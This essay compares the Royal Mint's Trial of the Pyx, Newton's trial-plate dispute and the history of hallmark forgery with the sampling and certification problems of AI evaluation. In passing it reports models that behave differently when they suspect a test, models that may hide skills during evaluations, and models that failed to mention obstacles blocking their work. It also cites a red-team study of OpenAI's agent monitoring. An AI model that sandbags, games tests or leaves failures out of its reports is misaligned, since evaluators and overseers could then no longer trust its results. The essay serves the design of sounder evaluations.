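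Newton also had an explanation for how the standard had moved. The jury of 1707 had bought its gold from his deputy, "Mr Carlich", instead of refining its own, and the jurors marvelled that he could get it so fine. By law a standard plate contained 22 parts of "fine gold" in 24, and fine gold meant gold that lost no weight in an ordinary assay, which used two baths of acid. Newton knew that a third and a fourth bath would purify it further. In Newton and the Mint's *Complaint about trial plates*, he told the Treasury that refiners could now make gold almost half a grain finer than 24 carats. This was possible because the trade counted gold as 24 carats after the usual assay, which left some impurity behind. If the jurors diluted Carlich's gold in the usual proportions, they would have produced a plate too fine by a little under half a grain, which agrees with Newton's measurement.

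The jurors thought that no gold could be too fine for the Mint. Newton says they accepted the plate as a standard for money but "absolutely refused" to be bound by it when making their own wares. Merchants who brought gold to the Mint would have lost money, since each pound of their metal would have made fewer coins. Newton put their loss at 4 or 5 shillings per pound weight of gold, or about half of one per cent.

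The case against Newton is that he was judging his own work. He even drafted a petition against the plate on behalf of merchants and goldsmiths, which the Newton Project has transcribed. According to the editors' catalogue note, he seems never to have submitted it. The disputed quarter of a grain is also no larger than the error he expected in a single assay, although averaging should have made that error much smaller.

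The 1713 result is the hardest to reconcile with Newton's claim. A single assay could easily miss an excess of a sixth of a grain in the 1688 plate, but an excess of five-twelfths of a grain in the 1707 plate should have left some trace, even with an unlucky error in the opposite direction. Yet the jury reported that all three plates were standard and agreed with one another. Either Newton's assays were off, or the jurors were careless or preferred not to find fault with a plate their own trade had made. In *The Royal Mint*, an article the Mint sponsored, Irvine (2024) says that Newton proved the plate too fine. That is too strong given the 1713 result, although Newton's explanation is plausible and fits his figures well.

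Newton got his way regardless. At the 1716 trial, jurors compared his coins with plates dated 15 October 1688 and found the coins standard (Newton and the Mint, *Result of pyx trial held 29 August 1716*). His new contract of 1718 formally restored the plates from before 1707. By his own measurements, the 1688 plate was also slightly too fine, but people had worked to it for decades.

Newton's suggestions for preventing another such dispute were better than his conduct in this one. He wanted jurors to report any disagreement between the plate and the assay, and to repeat a doubtful test, especially if the Mint's officers asked. He also wanted them to refer a doubtful verdict to the Queen and her Council with the facts set out. Otherwise, he warned, the goldsmiths could alter the standard each time they made a new plate. *Holograph queries about standards of trial plates* (Newton and the Mint)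 proposes keeping a piece of the fine gold itself in the Exchequer so that future juries could match their raw material to it.

William Roberts-Austen, the Mint's chemist from 1870, found that the metals in the 1829 trial plates were unevenly distributed, so the assay result depended on where the assayer cut his sample from the plate. The replacements made in 1873 were pure gold and pure silver, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *William Chandler Roberts-Austen*. The Mint made them and the Goldsmiths' Company verified them, reversing their earlier roles.

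A trial plate can also accurately represent a bad standard. The Royal Mint Museum's *Henry VIII silver trial plate* describes a plate of less than 800 fineness from the years of the king's debasement of the coinage.

### What metal has and AI models lack

Despite these disputes, precious metal is about as easy to certify as anything can be. It has four advantages, and AI evaluation has trouble matching each of them. Fineness is a single quantity that stays the same after the test. The parties can divide a physical reference among themselves. Another assayer can repeat the test on another piece of the same alloy and expect nearly the same answer. And the metal does not behave differently because somebody is testing it.

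People want to know whether a model is capable or safe, but an evaluator has to choose something narrower to measure, and others may dispute the choice. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, gave models bugs from real software projects and ran automatic tests on their repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) instead grades a model on whether a project's maintainer would accept its work. Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer are both reasonable definitions of good programming, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The disagreement goes deeper for safety, because evaluators also have to decide which harms matter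 and how likely they must be to count.

The Tudor silversmiths had a milder form of this problem. They disagreed about which weight the law meant, but everybody agreed that the law was about silver. One clear sentence in the indenture could have settled their dispute, but no such sentence will define a safe model.

A benchmark also has to serve as the reference, and it is much easier to compromise than a trial plate. The Mint kept two pieces of the plate in the Tower, where Newton's staff could study them freely. This was harmless because a coin could match the plate only if it contained the right proportion of gold. If a developer has the benchmark questions, or if they leak into a model's training text, the model can score well without having the ability the questions were meant to measure. OpenAI also complained that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training.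 Evaluators can keep questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, which were the other major flaw in that benchmark.

Evaluators also replace benchmarks every year or two, because the old ones leak or become too easy. Each replacement repeats the risk of 1707, that a change of reference will look like a change in the thing measured. The 1713 trial suggests an inexpensive precaution: running the old and new references side by side before retiring the old one. An evaluator could also include an older, well-studied model in every round of tests, as an assayer includes a check piece. If that model's score changes, something in the test has changed.

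Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than repeating an assay because the result depends on the prompt, the software tools around the model and the time it gets. Anthropic's headline score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, measures the model working with tools. Instructions can matter as much as tools. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An evaluator who tested the models without those instructions would rate their candour lower than one who tested them in Codex, even if both evaluators worked correctly.

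Newton's assayers had a similar difficulty. More acid would always yield slightly finer gold, so they agreed to stop after two baths, with acid of the usual strength and a strip of the usual thinness. Evaluators could make their results comparable in the same way, by fixing and publishing their prompts, tools and time limits. Comparable results are enough for a merchant, provided that everyone he trades with stops at two baths. But a regulator who worries about cyberattacks also wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model with better prompts and more time than the evaluator had.

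According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 produced output expressing suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also describes more signs of evaluation awareness.

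A model that behaves well because it recognizes a likely test is a worse problem than a plated coin. A forger plates the coin, and an assayer can find the plating by cutting deeper. The model may behave this way without its developer's help, and the developer may be as misled as the evaluator. There is also no obvious equivalent of cutting deeper. Outsiders with access to the model's internal workings can look for signs of this recognition, but their methods are much less reliable than a file and a cupel.

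### Where an assay is still possible

AI evaluation can still work, because much of the difficulty comes from asking broad questions. An evaluator can instead ask whether a model finds and exploits a given list of software flaws, with specified tools, in under ten hours. Other evaluators could repeat that test. If the flaws are new, so that the model can't have learned the answers, success is strong evidence of the ability, whether or not the model suspected it was being tested, because it couldn't exploit the flaws without the skill. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it can hide a skill it has.

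A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than success, since the model may have held back or the evaluator may have prompted it badly. A narrow test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Hallmarking requires a test that works in both directions, and a metal assay does, because a result of 750 parts of gold per thousand rules out 700 as firmly as 800.

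Audits of documented practices come closer to an assay in this respect. A safety framework may commit a company to testing every model before internal use, or to keeping certain records for a year. An auditor with access to the logs can check whether the company did so. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. Understanding this finding doesn't require a theory of machine intelligence, and OpenAI could start monitoring the runs and let an outsider confirm it. A company can still falsify its logs or show the auditor only its best-run departments, but auditors in other fields have long experience with both kinds of fraud.

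An auditor who checks only compliance does not certify that the framework is adequate. A developer may follow a weak framework to the letter, just as Henry VIII's debased coins matched his trial plate. Of the two checks in the FRONTIER Act, the yearly compliance audit resembles an assay, while the IVO's judgement of whether a framework is adequate is more like deciding how fine sterling should be. In 1710 Newton complained that the goldsmiths had begun to decide this without anyone's authority.

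## How samples are chosen and how much error is allowed

Newton's contract with the Crown specified the fineness of his gold, which coins the jury would examine, and how far those coins could depart from the standard. The sampling rules were good, and an AI auditor could borrow most of them. The allowance for error was based on a mathematical mistake and gave mint masters more room than was needed to account fairly for chance.

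### One coin from every batch

Newton summarised the sampling rules in notes that The Newton Project has transcribed. The Mint struck coins in batches called journeys. Once a batch was complete, the Warden, the Master and the Comptroller locked it away, and the Warden took two coins from it. The Assaymaster tested one in front of all three officers before the merchants who had supplied the metal could collect their money. The other was sealed and placed in the Pyx, a box that the three officers kept locked until the jury met.

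The record of the 1716 trial, which Newton and the Mint reproduce, lets us estimate the sampling rate. In the 13 months before the trial, the Mint coined 34,610 pounds weight of gold. The box held 2,306 gold coins, or one for every 15 pounds of gold, which made about 667 guineas.

Each step blocked a particular trick. The Warden picked the coin, so the Master could not hand over his best work. He picked one from every batch, so the Master could not take care only with the batches struck just before a trial. The seal and the shared locks made it hard to swap a coin afterwards, since a dishonest officer needed the help of two colleagues. The officers did not always get on, which made them less likely to collude. In another of the memoranda transcribed by The Newton Project, Newton complains that the Warden "fell into a passion" because Newton had left blanks for his fellow officers' names in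 a draft warrant.

An older procedure sampled coins that had already piled up. Stigler quotes a description from 1280, in which the Master and the Changer, the officer who exchanged bullion and old money for new coin, mixed the heap thoroughly by hand on a table. The Changer then took handfuls from the middle, moving round nine or ten times, until he had six pounds. Without the mixing, anyone who knew where the Changer would reach could have put good coins there. Stigler thinks the parties were too suspicious of each other to have accepted a sample that didn't look random to them. Their suspicion led them to something close to random sampling, though no one in 1280 had a theory of it.

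A sample can only represent the coins that somebody has counted. The Mint's contract therefore required its three officers to record all the bullion that came in and to keep books of every melting, which they signed monthly. When people brought in old plate to be coined, Newton, as Master, wanted witnesses at the melting because "the Master alone is not to be trusted" with it.

The mint at Königsberg in Prussia had no warden and apparently kept no accounts. *Premodern Debasement* (Volckart 2017) reports that when the duke's councillors questioned the mint master in 1527, they learned that he had been striking coins on his own initiative. He said he had used his own silver and what was left in the crucibles, and had done so only to meet his personal expenses. Volckart sees no sign that this was unusual. The Holy Roman Empire had about 500 mints around 1500, and most of them worked for small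 towns, lords or abbeys that could not afford supervisors. Even if a jury had tested every coin in a Königsberg pyx, it would have learned nothing about the coins the master kept out of it.

### An allowance that grew too fast

No mint could cut every piece to exactly the right weight, so coins were allowed a margin of error, called the remedy. Newton's remedy was 40 grains per pound (5,760 grains), or 0.7%, for errors of weight and fineness combined. For a guinea, which weighed about 129 grains, that was roughly 0.9 grain.

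Errors in either direction did harm. Stigler explains that if coins were too light, the mint was cheating the people who supplied the gold, and others might refuse the coins. If some were too heavy, merchants would pick them out, melt them and have the metal coined again at a profit.

The jury weighed coins in bulk, perhaps a hundred at a time. This was sensible, because weighing a hundred coins separately would have introduced a hundred small reading errors. The mistake was to enlarge the allowance in proportion to the number of coins. If one guinea could be 0.9 grain light, a hundred could be 90 grains light.

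Random errors add up more slowly than that, because heavy coins partly offset light ones. If the weights of single coins vary independently with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of *σ*, the total weight of *n* coins has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. For a hundred coins the multiplier is 10, so an allowance of 9 grains would have been as generous for the batch as 0.9 grain was for a single coin. Abraham de Moivre worked out the square-root rule, for a simple kind of chance event, only around 1730, when the Trial of the Pyx was nearly six centuries old by Stigler's dating.

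A master who can control his average has an incentive to exploit the excess allowance. Suppose he aims to make each guinea 0.85 grain light, with a standard deviation of 0.45 grain around that target. Nearly half his guineas will then be lighter than the contract allowed for a single coin. But if the jury weighs 2,308 of them together, the total should be more than 100 grains inside the limit, with a standard deviation of only about 22 grains, so he would almost never fail. With a box of just 25 coins, he would fail almost three times in ten, because chance variation would be larger relative to his margin. Under this kind of rule, a larger sample protects a master who works close to the limit.

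Stigler reports limited evidence that mint masters gradually learned how light they could safely make their coins, and adds that the English accused the French of doing so. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, suggests that insiders could also profit from the loose allowance by collecting the many overweight coins it let the mint strike, then melting and recasting them at the proper weight. His account needs some care, since he gives the ounce 360 grains when the troy ounce has 480. The scheme would also have been hard to carry out in Newton's time, because the Mint had to return a full weight of coin to each merchant and any coin an insider removed would have left the delivery short.

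Weighing in bulk also hides how much the coins vary. A box of equal numbers of very heavy and very light guineas can have a perfect total. HistData's *Trial of the Pyx*, the guide to a historical dataset, describes a much more detailed test in 1848, which classified 10,000 gold sovereigns by how far each departed from the standard. The remedy had by then fallen to 12 grains on the pound, or about a quarter of a grain per sovereign. Multiplying even this smaller remedy by the number of coins, as in the old method, would have allowed the 10,000 sovereigns to be 2,562 grains light in total, compared with 26 grains under the square-root rule.

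### Newton's gold in 1716

The 1716 record shows how much the choice of rule mattered. The jury opened a box containing 2,292 guineas, 12 half-guineas and two five-pound pieces, which came to £2,308 by count at the Mint's nominal rate of £1 to the guinea. The Mint had coined £1,540,145 in gold during the period, so the sample was about 0.15% of output.

At 44½ guineas to the pound, £2,308 in coin should have weighed 298,743 grains. The coins weighed 297,894.

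| Quantity | Grains |
|---|---|
| Shortfall in the weight of the box | 849 |
| Full remedy, at 40 grains on the pound | 2,069 |
| Half the remedy, used as the limit for weight | 1,034 |
| Allowance for the same coins under the square-root rule | 43 |

The shortfall was worth £6 11s 3d. The person who did the calculation compared it with half the remedy, £7 19s 9d, and noted that £1 8s 6d remained. The other half was presumably for errors of fineness. Since the fineness was standard, the jury found everything within the contract.

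Under the square-root rule the same box would have failed, with a shortfall about twenty times the allowance. Chance cannot plausibly explain that. For random errors to produce such a shortfall even occasionally, the weights of single guineas would have needed a standard deviation of nearly 9 grains, or 7% of the coin. The average guinea must have been about 0.37 grain light. The 44 gold coins that the jury melted for the assay should have weighed exactly a pound, going by their face value, but they were 21 grains short. The silver was much closer to its proper weight, about 4 grains light in more than 7,000, though the box held only 41 silver coins.

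The square-root rule would have been too strict on its own because it allows only for errors that cancel out. Before the trial, the examiners compared the Exchequer's standard weights with those at Goldsmiths' Hall and found a difference of 18 grains in 512 ounces. On a box of this size, that comes to 22 grains, or half the square-root allowance. An error in the weights shifts every measurement in the same direction, so the total error grows in proportion to *n*. A better contract would have had two allowances, a very small one multiplied by *n* for errors in the weights and a larger one multiplied by √*n* for variation between coins. Even under those terms, Newton's box would have failed by a factor of about 13.

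The shortfall does not amount to fraud, since the coins met the contract and Newton had little to gain from making them light. *Newton and the Mint* summarises a memorandum in which he explains who kept the difference, using silver as his example. Under the old system, the Mint made 62 shillings from a pound of silver and paid 60 to the supplier and 2 to the Crown. If a pound made more than 62 shillings, the Master owed the surplus to the Crown, and if it made fewer, the Crown covered the deficit. The Coinage Act then required the Master to give the supplier the whole pound weight in new coin, however many shillings that was. In the draft that The Newton Project has transcribed, Newton wrote that he could no longer "get or lose" by the number of shillings.

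In his summary of the contract, gold coin also went back to the suppliers by weight. The merchants who brought in gold therefore received the extra guineas, about one for every eight pounds of metal. If the whole year's output was as light as the sample, they received roughly £4,400 more in coin than the nominal rate implied. The Master earned nothing extra, because his fee was 6s 6d for each pound weight of gold coin. But the old clause was still in his contract, so he asked whether the King could demand the surplus from him after he had already paid it to the merchants.

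It isn't clear why the gold was light. The moniers, who struck the coins, may have cut the metal slightly thin. Newton may have preferred to err on the light side, because people melted heavy guineas. According to the Royal Mint Museum's *Isaac Newton*, he wanted coins of the correct weight that varied as little as possible from one another, and he claimed unprecedented exactness. He may well have made the coins consistent without getting their weight quite right, since nearly identical coins can all be a third of a grain too light.

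### A tolerance that paid the king

In medieval France, the looseness also made money for the ruler. Gandal and Sussman (1997), in *Asymmetric information and commodity money*, study how the crown monitored private mint masters. The crown fined masters whose coins fell below standard, but its method of measuring fineness favoured them. Gandal and Sussman conclude that this encouraged masters to make poor coins, a practice their subtitle calls "tickling the tolerance", and they estimate the income it brought the crown.

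Suppose officials always rounded the result up by two parts in a thousand. A master who aimed two parts low would pass every time. Under the old English rule, the king could share in this gain because the surplus coins went to the Crown.

Stigler attributes the excessive English allowance to a lack of mathematical knowledge. The French crown, by contrast, had a financial reason to leave its measurements as they were, which a better formula would not have removed. AI regulators can hire statisticians to solve the mathematical problem, but a government that wants its own country's developers to stay ahead may still prefer a generous tolerance. Whoever sets the allowance should therefore gain nothing from a loose one and should have to explain publicly how they arrived at it.

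### How many test runs are enough

A coin trial mostly tests the average, because one light guinea does little harm and the jury wants to know about the coinage as a whole. An AI evaluator is often looking for a rare failure, such as a model helping with one dangerous request after refusing 999 others. An evaluator who only averaged the answers would give that model an excellent score and miss the problem.

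If a fault occurs in a share *q* of cases, each independent sample has a probability of 1 − *q* of missing it. The chance that at least one of *n* samples shows the fault is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a fault in one case per thousand, 100 samples give a 10% chance of seeing it, 1,000 give 63%, and about 3,000 give 95%.

| How often the fault occurs | Independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
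|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Dividing 3 by the frequency of a fault gives roughly the number of independent samples needed to be fairly confident of seeing it at least once. Conversely, an evaluator who finds no faults in 3,000 independent samples can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, but not that it is zero. If a service handles ten million conversations a day, a fault that occurs in one conversation per thousand still happens 10,000 times a day.

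For short questions and answers, 3,000 runs take little computing, but an agent may work on a single task for hours. If each task takes ten hours, 3,000 runs take 30,000 hours of computing, although many can run at once. A person or program also has to recognise the fault when it appears. If this grader misses half of the faults, the evaluator needs twice as many samples.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, and AI test runs often aren't. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 30 prompts 100 times. If the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the chance of finding a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand is about 3%. Survey statisticians have a formula for when the responses are only partly alike. If there are *m* runs per prompt, with a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same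 prompt, *n* runs give about as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for finding faults that appear in only some runs of the same prompt.

The Mint's officers faced the same problem, because coins from one batch, or "journey", were likely to share faults. The jury would have learned less from a second coin from the same journey than from a coin from another. Taking one coin from every journey spread the sample about as widely as possible.

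The table's other assumption, that the evaluator samples at random from the cases that matter, is harder to satisfy. People write test prompts, usually in a few languages and with particular dangers in mind, rather than drawing them at random from actual use. Suppose a fault appears only in conversations that last several hours, which make up one in a thousand conversations. An evaluator who tests only short conversations will not find it, whether they do 3,000 runs or three million.

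Deliberately difficult prompts have the opposite bias. Testers use them because they find faults faster than a random sample would, but the failure rate on them is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use can also change. An underweight guinea did not make other guineas lighter, but someone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can post it online, and a fault that affected one conversation in a million may affect thousands the same day.

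Small samples also produce misleading extremes. Wainer points out that the American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are those with the highest. One case more or less changes a small county's rate a lot. The same will happen in a safety report that divides its results into many categories. If a model fails 4% of the time on one type of prompt, it still has a 36% chance of a perfect score on a sample of 25. A reader who ignores the sizes of the categories may mistake the least-tested one for the safest.

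Real usage records are more representative than test prompts, and an evaluator can draw them at random. But they exist only after release, when some of the harm has already happened, and they include private conversations. They are also incomplete if the developer doesn't keep some customers' conversations. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run it without leaving the developer any records. An evaluator needs both kinds of sample and should report a separate failure rate for each, because a combined rate wouldn't show how often the model fails in either one.

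### Who chooses the model and the records

At present, the developer usually chooses the sample that the outside evaluator tests, and can often change the model afterward. If the Master of the Mint had picked a few guineas for the jury himself and changed his alloy the following week, the jury could not have known whether he was honest.

A developer also has more to choose from than a mint master did. It saves many versions of a model during training, may run several variants at once, and can give each one different instructions and filters. Even a careful company may send the evaluator an early version because the final one isn't ready. To draw a fair sample, the evaluator needs a complete list of these versions and the right to pick from it.

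A developer could adapt the Pyx by saving a copy of its model at fixed points in training, and whenever it changes a model in use, and lodging a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and any alteration to the file would change it. The evaluator could later choose which copies to test and use the fingerprints to show that the developer had not replaced them. The copies would stay on the developer's own computers, which avoids sending valuable files to outsiders. An evaluator inside the company could take the sample in person, filling the Warden's role.

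This arrangement would not reveal a model that the developer left off the list. The Mint addressed this problem by having officers record incoming bullion so that they could compare it with the coin that went out. An auditor might track computing power in the same way. Knowing how much the developer used, the auditor could ask what each large block of it produced and look for training runs that account for any computing power left unexplained.

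The detection formula works best on records of a company's own conduct, because they are countable and an auditor can draw them at random. Suppose a company has promised to test every model version before internal use, but eight of the 400 versions it has put into use were untested. An auditor who picks 50 records at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the eight. With 150 records, the chance is 98%. These figures don't apply if the company picks the records, because it can easily supply 150 for versions that were tested.

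Even embedded evaluators may not choose freely, since OpenAI retains a say in what its evaluators see. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could easily improve on this. Their contracts could let them draw items at random from a complete list, and require the company to explain in writing whenever it withholds an item they draw.

### Aiming just inside a threshold

A safety framework often resembles the remedy, because a developer can get close to a published limit without breaking it. Suppose a framework requires costly safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. A developer whose model is near the limit has a reason to prefer a score of 19%, even if no one at the company intends to deceive anyone.

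A model can stay within a limit by chance. If the limit is 20 successes on a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 22% has about a 37% chance of meeting it. A developer that draws three fresh sets of tasks and reports only the lowest score has about a 75% chance. The developer can also lower the score by giving the model less time or a less helpful prompt, and no statistical rule will correct for that.

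A stricter rule would require the developer to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 20%. The model would then have to score 13 or less on 100 tasks, or about 178 or less on 1,000. This reverses the incentive in the Mint's contract. The developer of a safe model benefits from a larger test, because the model can pass with a score closer to the limit, and the developer of a bad one can't rely on a lucky small sample. However, some safe models will fail small tests, and their developers will have to pay for larger ones.

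The rule doesn't help against a developer that can control its model's true rate, as a skilled mint master could control his average weight. Such a developer can train the model to 17% and pass a large test honestly. If 17% is safe, there is nothing wrong with this. If it is nearly as dangerous as 21%, the problem is the single step from no safeguards to expensive ones. If safeguards grew stronger as the score rose, developers would gain less by scoring just below any particular number.

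The old English rule dealt with the gain more directly, by making the Master hand the surplus to the Crown. A developer that avoids having to add a safeguard saves months of work and may get to market first, and nobody can take those gains back afterwards. The evaluator can at least publish the score, the number of tasks and the number of attempts, so that outsiders notice when a company's models repeatedly score just below the threshold. The 1716 jury formally found only that the coins were within the remedies, and the evidence that the average guinea was light survives in the weights and sums that accompanied the verdict.

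## What a mark certifies, and how marks were forged

A hallmark has to fit on objects as small as a teaspoon, so it reduces an assay to a few symbols, without the calculations that the 1716 jury could record beside its verdict. The symbols stay on the silver for as long as the piece exists. Someone who buys the spoon a century later can still use them, but a forger can also copy them.

### Reading the marks

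A silver beaker hallmarked in London in 2018 can carry five marks. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Hallmarking* explains them, and the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *2018 Date Letter* (2018) gives the date letter for that year.

| Mark | On the beaker | Meaning | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's mark | Initials in a shield | Who submitted the beaker | The sponsor |
| Traditional fineness mark | Lion | Sterling silver | The office |
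| Fineness number | 925 | 925 parts of silver per thousand | The office |
| Office mark | Leopard's head | London tested it | The office |
| Date letter | Lower-case t | Hallmarked in 2018 | Originally, the wardens of that year |

London uses two typefaces and 45 shield shapes for sponsors' marks, so 90 makers with the same initials could each have a different one.

The date letter originally followed the wardens' terms of office because the wardens were liable for bad work. McKinley explains in *The Date Letter on English Hallmarked Silver* that the Company changed the letter when it elected new wardens, on a date that varied from year to year. The letter for 1567–68 was a *k*, and the Company added a dot below it when one warden, Richard Rogers, had to retire partway through the year and Thomas Keeling replaced him. The letter identified the wardens in charge, though not strictly the assayer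 who did the test. Parliament did not require a mark for the year itself until 1697.

The office destroys its date punches at the end of each year, so nobody can later use them to backdate a piece.

### Genuine marks on the wrong silver

From 1 June 1720, silversmiths owed a duty of sixpence per troy ounce on new plate. McKinley's *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"* describes how excise officers collected it. A silversmith sent them a list of his newly hallmarked wares, they came to weigh the plate, and he had up to six weeks to pay. Because the duty applied to hallmarked plate, he could escape it by avoiding the hallmark.

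Some silversmiths left their work unmarked, or struck their own mark several times so that it looked like a set of hallmarks. Others cut the marks out of an old or small piece and soldered them into a new one. The duty on a 30-ounce coffee pot was 15 shillings. A silversmith could have saved 14 shillings by sending the assay office a two-ounce dish instead, paying one shilling in duty, and moving the dish's marks to the pot.

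Parliament taxed silver when it received its quality mark, so even makers whose silver met the standard had a reason to avoid the test. One such maker, Paul de Lamerie, was among the most famous silversmiths of the period and left some of his plate unmarked. He later sat on the Goldsmiths' Company committee that drafted a new law against such evasion.

The Company tried several remedies. In January 1730 its wardens ordered the assay office to strike the marks as far apart as possible, so that nobody could cut them out together. McKinley reports in *The Introduction of Mechanical Marking by the London Goldsmiths' Company* that influential silversmiths objected and the Company withdrew the order two months later. From about 1758 the office used a press that struck all its marks at once, in a fixed order and with regular spacing. At first it used the press only on large flat pieces such as salvers.

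A change of punches in July 1739 was a more lasting aid to detecting forgeries. The new punches had indented outlines, which the office kept until May 1756. McKinley describes a coffee pot whose marks looked plausible individually but were wrong in combination, because the lion and leopard had the new outlines and the date letter had the old one.

Experts also look for the join. *Antique Silver and the Law*, the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's guide for dealers, recommends looking for solder lines, distorted metal and marks in the wrong place for that kind of object. Radiography shows inserted patches clearly. A simpler test is to breathe on the silver, because the condensation reveals the seam. But McKinley describes fake cream jugs that pass the breath test because the forger made a whole side of the base from the stem of a genuine teaspoon. These fakes can still be identified because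 small spoons of that period did not carry the leopard's head mark.

### Lyon, Twinam and the false punches

Forgers who used their own punches left no seam around the marks. Some eighteenth-century forgers made these punches by pressing soft, heated metal into genuine marks, but the punches left shallow, blurred impressions. On fakes by Edward Feline, the maker's mark is much sharper than the other marks because he could legally own that punch. Other forgers cast copies of whole pieces, including the marks. Marks on cast copies of a fork sit in exactly the same place, whereas those on a genuine set vary slightly in position because someone struck each fork by hand.

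Forgery became more profitable once collectors could read the date letters. Octavius Morgan published the first successful table of London's letters in 1853, and demand for old silver grew. The Company had introduced the letters to trace negligent wardens, but they now also helped set the price of a piece.

On 25 July 1898, police and assay officers searched the premises of Reuben Lyon, a dealer in High Holborn, and seized more than 300 pieces with forged or transposed marks. The Company could not prove that Lyon had made the marks or knew they were false, so it recovered a £10 penalty for each article instead of prosecuting him for a crime. The government's account of the case is in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

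The following March, police searched the home of Charles Twinam, a working silversmith in Holloway. *The Trial of Charles Twinam, Silversmith* reproduces the evidence from the Old Bailey. In a locked kitchen cupboard, the searchers found a box of steel punches, including lions, leopards' heads, date letters and the marks of dead makers. They found 40 or 50 more punches upstairs. Herbert Robinson, the Company's chief officer at the assay office, listed silver that he believed Twinam had marked with these punches. One of his lists adds up to 403 pieces, including 222 spoons and 72 forks.

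Twinam claimed that a travelling dealer had left the punches with him 14 years earlier and that he had never used them. But some of the punches were moist with oil, and hammering had kept the tops bright. James Garrard, a goldsmith with fifty years' experience, thought some of the silver was less than two months old. Two trays with the date letter for 1724 contained coins of George III, who became king in 1760. The jury convicted Twinam, and he received five years' penal servitude.

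About four years before, a pawnbroker had sent some of Twinam's "antique" silver to be sold and learned that the marks were forged. He got his money back and returned the silver to Twinam, who apparently went on making more.

After the trial the Company sent a booklet illustrating the forged marks to 600 outlets. In *Spurious Marks on English Silver*, Foster went through the catalogue, which covered about 50 false makers' marks on more than 500 pieces. Many of the mistakes in the forgeries were careless. One mark was an almost exact copy of one used by Garrard's firm, but the forger had put it on candlesticks dated before the firm registered it. Dozens of spoons had no date letter.

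The catalogue probably has mistakes too. Trevor Downes, in notes to Foster's article, points out that the staff at Goldsmiths' Hall had little experience of old makers' marks and had to sort the silver quickly. Later accounts have also confused details of the case. The Antiques Trade Gazette's *Lyon and Twinam case 1898* states that Twinam was convicted of supplying Lyon's fakes. He plausibly supplied them, but the charge was possessing the punches. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Smoking guns and instruments of deception* reports that the punches were never found, but the trial evidence contradicts this.

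Modern forgers have worked in much the same way. In 2007 police found 53 false punches at the home of Peter Ashley-Russell, who had made an estimated 450 pieces and sold through online auctions. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Counterfeit cases* notes that a photograph on the internet would not have revealed the forgeries. An expert valued the 39 trial exhibits at £20,000, about £500 each. Foster had observed in 1899 that cheap fakes attract less suspicion. In another case, from 2008, the fakes drew suspicion because there were so many. An auction house offered more than 120 boatswain's whistles in one sale, and two experts doubted about 50 of them. Metal tests confirmed that the forger had built modern whistles around marked strips of silver from old dessert knives.

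### Altered after marking

The most common illegal silver on the market has genuine marks, still on the piece they were struck on, but someone has altered the piece since the assayer correctly tested it. For example, they may have turned a tankard into a jug, or added a figure of an apostle to an ordinary eighteenth-century spoon.

Under *Meaning of approved hallmarks, etc* (2009), a section of Britain's Hallmarking Act, an article counts as unhallmarked after an improper alteration, even though the marks are still there. An assay office that receives such an article may cancel the marks. The London office strikes them through but leaves them readable. It can also legalise some additions by testing the new part and marking it separately.

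Not every repair has this effect. On an older piece, a silversmith may add up to 5 grams of silver, or half the piece's weight if that is less, without permission. The new metal must be at least as fine as the old, and the piece must keep its character and uses.

### Codes that lead to a record

A laser can give each article its own code, unlike a steel punch, which makes the same impression every time. The Pioneer's *Over 77 lakh silver jewellery hallmarked with HUID number in 1 year* (2026) describes India's Hallmark Unique Identification (HUID), a laser-marked code of six letters and digits, which allows about 2.2 billion combinations. India introduced HUID for silver in September 2025, and more than 7.7 million pieces received a code within a year. Under the old system, 3.2 million pieces were hallmarked in the 2024–25 financial year.

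Buyers can check a code in a free government app, as Business Today's *Dhanteras 2026* (2026) explains. A forger who invents a code risks being caught immediately. He can still copy a real code from another ring, and the lookup alone won't catch him unless the record describes the ring well enough to tell the two rings apart. Business Standard's *Hallmarked but not pure?* (2026) advises buyers to also check the weight and have the purity tested.

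### What a hallmark leaves out

Even a genuine hallmark on an unaltered piece does not certify that the piece is well made, attractive, fairly priced or safe to wear. Business Companion's *Hallmarking*, a guide for British traders, covers the marks but refers readers elsewhere for the limits on nickel, lead and cadmium in jewellery.

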